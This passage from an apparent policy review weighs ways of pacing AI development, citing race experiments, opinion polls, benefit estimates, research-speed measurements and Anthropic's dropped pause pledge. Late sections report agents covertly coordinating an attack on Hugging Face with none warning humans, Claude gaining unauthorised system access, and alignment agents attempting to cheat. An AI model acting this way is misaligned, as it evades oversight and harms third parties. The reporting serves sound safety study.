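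The size of this effect depends on how far progress relies on computing rather than on clever ideas. In Gan's model, halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent adds only four months, and cutting it to 15 percent adds about seven. The link is stronger in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), where halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But that model assumes that better software alone won't set off runaway progress, and a cap would be weakest if it did. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent speed-up once one allows for growth in the company's research computing. If so, caps would slow developers more than people who credit AI with most of the speed-up would expect.

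### Cap the computing, or demand proof of safety?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about which kind of rule to rely on most. Amodei would rather block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. Developers could then move quickly while their models were harmless and would have to stop only for a specific reason.

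The project's own researchers used to view this approach more favourably. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues called a risk limit enforced by outside assessors their best guess at the ideal regime, though they said it needed more preparation than the alternatives. They liked that it would reward a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved, which a computing cap does not do. They also objected that a fixed cap gains most of its time early, when models are still weak, although time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research.

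By November the project was arguing that it was too early to rely on such judgments. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgments while companies pressed them for approval, and dangerous models would probably go ahead, officially approved. He adds that a company's discoveries can be stolen before it releases anything, and that rivals find it hard to believe a promise to stop later. For now he would forbid the use of models less than six months old in AI research, limit how much computing power companies use for that research, or both.

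Westover's objection also affects Gan's results. Gan bases the rate of safety progress on the supposed benefit of a well-run assessment regime, and the project now doubts that anyone could run one well.

Lifland and Westover differ from Amodei mainly over whether to slow down before risk assessments are reliable. Lifland agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block a dangerous model, and Westover still wants risk assessments to inform the pace. Westover's case for slowing down early is strong if assessors are likely to miss the danger, but if they can recognise it in time, a cap delays useful, harmless work for little gain.

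The choice also depends on when safety research is most productive. In Gan's baseline, researchers learn as much in a month at the start of the takeoff period as in a month at the end. Early delay is then worth more, which favours a cap, because researchers gain knowledge while models are less dangerous and that knowledge helps make every later model safer. If researchers learn much faster from stronger models, as Bostrom and Lifland and colleagues expect, a rule that takes effect later may do more good. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, so that the cap slows companies immediately and the waiting period slows them later.

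Either rule needs inspectors who can see what a company does with its chips. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even waiting periods need this, because a company could run a forbidden model on unmonitored computers. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job and that outside auditors check the records. They concede on their project's website that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

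If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a 15 percent cap could still work, because a company that cheated would reach only 21 percent. But the error would be a hundred times the research share that Gan's common rule allows. By Gan's figures, if every company secretly used 5 percent of its computing power for capability research, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 6 percent to 40 percent.

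## Experiments and surveys with people

Game theory and simulations rest on assumptions about how competitors respond to danger and to one another. Experiments can test whether people respond that way, at least when the prizes are small. Surveys can measure what pace people want, although people who want a slower pace may not accept what they would have to give up for it.

### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked people online to play rival companies in a technology race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and 340 finished. The average age was about 28, and 44 percent came from South Africa. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

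Players competed in pairs. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Players also earned a few points in each round:

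| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 points | 2 points |

Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing every point from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

These rules give players a strong incentive to take a small risk. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright. Even in the 90 percent group, that player has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and gets about 99 points on average. But if both players in that group always choose Unsafe, they average about 7 points each.

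After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between 60 and 90 percent, although they had predicted that players would be more careful at 90. They also found that people's willingness to gamble, which they measured in a separate task, did not predict Unsafe choices, though they had expected it to.

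The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two groups, so the higher rate of Unsafe choices may partly reflect who took part. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age and sex.

### What leaders and followers did

Players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Some of this difference may come from pairs that chose Unsafe often throughout. With a separate baseline for each pair, the odds were 1.8 times as high if the player's own last choice was Unsafe, but only 1.3 times as high if it was Safe. The smaller difference could be due to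 chance.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely.

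The rules also gave followers a reason other than fear to take risks. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was going to lose anyway risked nothing by choosing Unsafe and earned more points each round. But a company that trails in a real race would not be safe from a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, a disaster ends both firms' profits.

Earlier contest experiments give some support to the idea that followers gamble more. Fernández Domingos and Han's review finds that people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or the winner takes most of the reward. In Nieken and Sliwka's *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010), two contestants each chose a safe or a risky strategy, and one could start with a lead. Their choices depended on the size of the lead and whether the two risky strategies tended to succeed or fail together. So a follower's behaviour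 depends on the details of the contest, and the AI race experiment tested only one set of rules.

### From online players to executives

A setback in the experiment cost a player at most about £2.40. Executives decide over months, with advisers and lawyers, and have billions of dollars at stake. That might make them more careful, or more tempted by the prize. The experiment can't show which, so its rate of Unsafe choices isn't an estimate of how often a company would cut corners on safety.

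Professionals with more at stake can also take more risks when they are behind. Genakos and Pagliero's *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012) studied competitive weightlifters, whose announced weights show how much risk they are taking. Those just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. This is better evidence about ambitious people under pressure, but a failed lift doesn't endanger other people's lives.

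The online experiment shows that a race can produce a lot of risk-taking without unusually reckless players. It is weaker evidence on whether companies could agree to slow down. Players could see each other's moves and accumulated risk, which is more than real rivals can see, but they could not talk, sign an agreement or ask a regulator for a common rule. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns next.

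### Playing companies and governments

Tabletop exercises let players negotiate, spy and go to war, but they produce recollections rather than measurements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. The account comes from the three people who ran the games between 2020 and 2024.

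Companies in the game usually stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. They sided with their own countries, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Players stole models and research secrets in almost every game. Interrupting the supply of chips slowed AI without stopping it and made the world less stable, which is a warning for anyone who hopes to gain time by denying chips to China.

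Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, but rivals seldom cooperated until a government stepped in, for example by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even then, players who had agreed to slow down often deceived each other. The organisers became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

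The game is useful mainly for finding moves that simpler models leave out. In Gan's simulation, for instance, companies can't steal each other's research and governments can't bomb computing centres. The game can't show that a race is inevitable, because its designers built it around one, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risk. Players also face no real consequences if their imaginary world ends.

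### What pace the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the survey, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans.

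Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten respondents wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30 percent of Americans surveyed wanted US companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI rather than stop it. The public therefore seems closer to supporting pacing than a pause. But it is unclear how long the pause in the Quinnipiac question would last, because evaluating a system's safety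 could take weeks of testing or, under the conditions of Plan S, decades.

Support for a slower pace also does not imply support for letting companies choose it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Respondents were also more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent). A pause designed to prevent loss of control would still leave existing models available for misuse.

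Americans' views on AI may not match those of people elsewhere. International surveys by the polling company Ipsos have found more excitement about AI in much of Asia and Latin America than in Europe and North America. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that Gallup found a similar divide, with more fear in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day. If developers needed the consent of most of the world's population, as Häggström proposes, polls of Americans would be a poor guide to whether they had it.

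### How the question changes the answer

The share of Americans who say "too fast" is fairly stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May. The other answers depend more on which options the survey offers. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did. Only 19 percent called the pace about right, compared with 27 percent in the AP-NORC survey.

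Offering a middle option has an even larger effect on answers about general attitudes. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. When Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, 52 percent said concerned, 9 percent said excited and 37 percent took the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 percent said harm while 34 percent said good. The negative answer led in all five surveys, but the size of the lead depended on the question.

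Questions about extinction give the widest range of answers:

- In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival".
- About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).
- Only 27 percent of voters called extinction from AI likely in a poll described by Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

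These answers are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably be very concerned and still call it unlikely. Roser goes too far in saying that the 73 percent believe the risk is real, since people can agree that something "could potentially" happen even if they think the chance is tiny.

Jain's poll also shows that these fears have little effect on politics. Only 6 percent of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two. These voters may not believe their own answer, or they may doubt that politicians can do anything about it. Either way, a politician who slowed AI down might win few votes for it.

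### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers are more divided about the pace. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2023, its third such survey since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 35 percent wanted AI to progress more slowly than it was then, 38 percent wanted faster progress, and 27 percent preferred the existing speed. It also reports that 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Half gave a probability of at least 5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

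About 20,000 researchers received invitations and 2,778 replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many questions assumed that AI was an existential threat. If other sceptics did the same, the survey overstates the field's concern. The answers also predate AI models that do much of the work of AI research, so they are weak evidence about the pace researchers would want now.

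Much of the disagreement stems from technical beliefs. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 percent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), agreement with the statement about turning off AI averaged 3.4 among experts who wanted to build AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted to build it. Experiments on whether models resist shutdown could therefore change some experts' views about how soon to build AGI.

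Forecasters have often expected too little from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

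These errors are a reason to be less confident that there is plenty of time to prepare. They don't show that researchers underestimate the chance of catastrophe, because a forecaster can misjudge how fast models will improve and still be right about how safe they will be.

### What would people give up?

Few polls mention the downsides of a slowdown. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But people who already think AI is moving too fast may see that delay as a second benefit. Fox News offered voters a choice between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. But Fox News did not ask whether they would still want caution if China took the lead.

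People's answers can change when a survey question mentions even a small cost. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if it would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. A question that mentioned the drawbacks of slowing AI down could similarly reduce support for a slowdown.

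For many people, the worst effect of delaying AI might be later medical treatment. Most respondents to a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs. The second-largest group expected medical advances along with serious risks, including mass unemployment and uncontrollable superintelligence. People in that group have reasons both to speed up AI and to delay it, but the survey did not measure how they would weigh those reasons.

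Their answer would matter a great deal to Bostrom's calculation for people alive today, because even a slight willingness to give up life expectancy for humanity's survival makes the best delay much longer. A survey could ask, for example, whether people would accept cancer cures five years later if the delay cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 percent. The answers would need careful interpretation, because people may not respond much to the exact probability. Players in the online race took the same risks whether the maximum chance of a setback was 60 or 90 percent.

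## Measurements of benefits, capability and safety progress

To weigh later cures against a smaller chance of catastrophe, people would need to know how much a delay would change each. The timing calculations also lack this information, so they assume how much AI would lower death rates or raise incomes, how soon a dangerous system would arrive, how risky it would be and how fast safety work would reduce that risk. Researchers have started to measure the benefits and the pace of AI progress, but they know much less about the risk and how fast it can fall.

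### Benefits so far

In Bostrom's and Jones's calculations, most of the value of advanced AI comes from longer lives, so medical results matter most. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

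The emergency cases are the better guide to everyday medicine, and a gap of 33 points is still large. But the study counted correct diagnoses, which save lives only if a treatment exists and the patient gets it in time.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles on public roads, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company did the analysis itself, and the result covers only the conditions in which it lets its cars drive. The result also shows little about deaths, because human drivers would have had only about three over that distance, at the American rate of a little over one per 100 million miles.

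Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, roughly 2 percent of all deaths. If driverless cars prevented 82 percent of those deaths, the world's death rate would fall by about 1.6 percent. Bostrom's model assumes that superintelligence would cut that rate by 97 percent.

MAI-DxO and Waymo's cars also exist already, so a pause in building more capable models would not take them away, but it would delay whatever later models could add. Mathematics offers a hint of what that might be, because progress there depends almost entirely on thinking. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A day after finding the proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).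 The next month, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open question about the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the start-up's system found the proof on the third day of a run.

These proofs support Amodei's argument that a shortage of talent holds back discovery. But mathematicians, unlike medical researchers, don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. A new drug usually takes most of a decade to go from its first human trial to approval, and most drugs that enter trials fail. AI might pick better candidates, and trials can go faster. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year, partly because so many people were catching the disease. A trial of a treatment for ageing could take much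 longer, because researchers might have to wait years to see whether the participants stayed healthy.

Clinical trials reduce the gain from hurrying. In Bostrom's model, people get the full medical benefit as soon as a launch succeeds. If the benefit took eight years to arrive, about 18 percent of people would die before receiving it, at the death rate he assumes. Delay would still do harm, since a drug discovered a year later will probably reach patients a year later.

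Measured economic gains are smaller still. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with it. Most of that is spending on AI rather than output from it, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Jones's calculations, by contrast, assume an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent every year. Furman's figures don't rule out such growth later, because companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology, but for now the income that people would lose through a delay is a forecast.

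### How fast are models improving?

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has made the most detailed outside estimate of how fast an AI developer is progressing. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

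The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

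The choice of baseline also matters. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. These models work through a problem in steps before answering, and they have improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period includes some reasoning models, so the recent doubling seems to come on top of an earlier speed-up.

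METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it is very unsure of that share. It is confident that faster growth in *training* compute is not the cause. Tadepalli's argument that AI accounts for less than half could still hold, because it is based on growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

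Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A lot can also depend on how Anthropic words its reports. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic thought a factor of two was plausible in the private version, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

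Tests of individual models suggest less dramatic progress. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 and found progress roughly in line with earlier trends. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it chose poor measures of success in a more open-ended research task. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had too few sufficiently hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this problem has since grown.

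Counting code avoids the shortage of hard tests, but the counts are difficult to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

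In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. Doubling the completion rate need not double the speed of research. If agents did 46 percent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.85 times as fast as without agents. At 23 percent, it would go 1.3 times as fast, so the gain from March to October would be about 40 percent.

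Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress as of October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. Weeks later, one of the lab's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help offset a slowdown in other sources of progress, but they are hard to reconcile without data that Google has not published.

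The evidence for a speed-up is therefore good at one company, suggestive at another and contradictory at a third. In the timing calculations, a faster pace brings forward the date when a dangerous system is ready. It also makes restraint harder for competing firms if safety work doesn't speed up too. In the worked example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep to a safe pace only if exceeding it carries a hazard of more than 5 percent a year. If racing became twice as fast while safety work continued at its old speed, each firm would give up three times as much growth by keeping to the safe pace, and the hazard would have to exceed 15 percent a year.

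METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, a central quantity in Gan's simulation. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Can AI speed up alignment research?

If AI is accelerating capability research, it might do the same for safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten alignment failures that people already knew how to measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents also tried to cheat 2.4 percent of the time, according to Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures*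 (2026), so a large automated programme would need someone to catch those attempts.

Beating experienced researchers is impressive, but this kind of problem suits AI. When a failure can be scored, an agent can try one idea after another and keep whatever improves the score. Researchers have no such score for a model that hides its aims, so they must first decide what to look for.

Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for chance. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the best model may have done little better than chance. Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found two of them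 near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

Expert opinion is an imperfect standard, since experts disagree and sometimes dismiss ideas that turn out to work. Even so, the two studies together suggest that AI can already speed up alignment work once people have defined the problem, and that people still have to choose the problems. This is relevant to the rate of safety progress in Bostrom's launch formula, but the rate can't be estimated from these studies, because nobody knows how much making a small model less sycophantic reduces the chance of catastrophe.

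### Low risk from limited models

Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from its current models as low. It raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, may recognise tests more often, and may change suddenly as they grow.

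Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that rating for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They based this fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

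METR had reached a similar verdict in May about the danger that Anthropic's models would automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because other evidence indicated that the model could not do the research. METR would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that by November METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it still considered the catastrophic risk low.

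Safety that depends on models being weak won't last once they become capable enough, so METR's reviews are good evidence about today's hazard but poor evidence about the risk of launching a far more capable system, which matters most in the timing calculations. The reviews are also less reassuring to developers if capabilities are now growing twice as fast.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents provided the clearest case so far of models evading control outside an experiment designed to tempt them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents set up an unsanctioned message board and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and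 Behaved* (2026) reports that they worked together to pursue goals that none could have achieved alone. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, conducted the investigation at OpenAI.

The investigators had records of 1,206 agents that were involved in some way, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to the explainer *The Hugging Face Incident*, METR found no evidence that any agent tried to warn a human. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. If he is right, tests that examine one agent at a time could miss an important danger.

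The incident is relevant to the danger before launch, which Bostrom's model leaves out, but it doesn't show how often such behaviour would lead to catastrophe. That is hard to estimate even by counting more incidents. For example, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet.

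Four in 481 million is a tiny proportion, presumably in part because the search deliberately covered a very wide range of material, including many transcripts in which Claude had no chance to break into anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it left out some runs with internet access. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the later search, so the count of four also depends on how well a model can recognise its own misconduct.

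### What would an extra year or two buy?

Amodei's claim that time is worth far more now than in 2023 has good support, because today's models give researchers real failures to study and can help fix some of them. But his larger claim, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, depends on how fast safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe. The table shows how different rates would change a hypothetical starting risk of 20 percent.

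| Fall in risk each year | Where the rate comes from | Risk after two years | Time to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Bostrom's slower assumption | 18% | 58 years |
| 10% | Bostrom's faster assumption | 16% | 28 years |
| 30% | Invented for comparison | 10% | 8 years |
| 64% | Gan's baseline, applied to this risk | 3% | 3 years |

Bostrom's two rates apply only until a dangerous system exists. Two years would hardly matter at those rates but would help a great deal at 30 percent or more. Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth.

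Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing *with high confidence* how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. The evidence favours this view. Anthropic's report wasn't enough for METR to confidently rule out misalignment in current models, and a superintelligence would be much harder to assess. The study of ten failures gives some hope of faster progress, but TASTE suggests that AI can't yet direct the research.

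Delaying dangerous capabilities by a year may also only restore the time researchers lost to the recent speed-up. If those capabilities were two years away at the old pace, and the pace has since doubled, they are now one year away. A one-year delay would give researchers the same two years they had before.

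## What single companies did under competition

Nobody has measured how fast safety work lowers the risk, so people have to judge developers partly by their conduct. Anthropic's conduct is the main test of Amodei's "race to the top", in which a careful company accepts real losses for safety and rivals copy it because they compete for the same staff and customers. Pessimists expect companies to keep the safety measures that demand little and drop those that could make them fall behind.

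The record alone can't settle this, because the cases are few, companies choose which ones to disclose, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. But outsiders can check whether anyone besides the company confirms that it made a sacrifice, and what other pressures were acting on a rival that followed its example.

### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful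 models".

Anthropic's promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that the policy's first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. If a rival was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, though it would also have to press the US government to act.

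Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.
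- The US government had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.
- One company could not meet the highest standards alone. The think tank RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Another reason, Williams and Freund report, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit it had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

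Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised to publish a report on overall risk every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. It turned more expensive measures, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's earlier approach, which was to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now promises less, and will do more only if others do too or if it has a clear lead.

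In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the change as basically the end of hard commitments, but thinks breaking a promise openly is better than breaking it silently later. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive for a similar reason. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

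This is close to what the pessimists would predict. Anthropic kept safeguards that it says had been manageable, and withdrew the promise that could have forced it to pause. But the pledge had never forced a pause, and Williams and Freund already doubted that it would. The change is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to promise than of what it would have done.

### Reaching its own threshold

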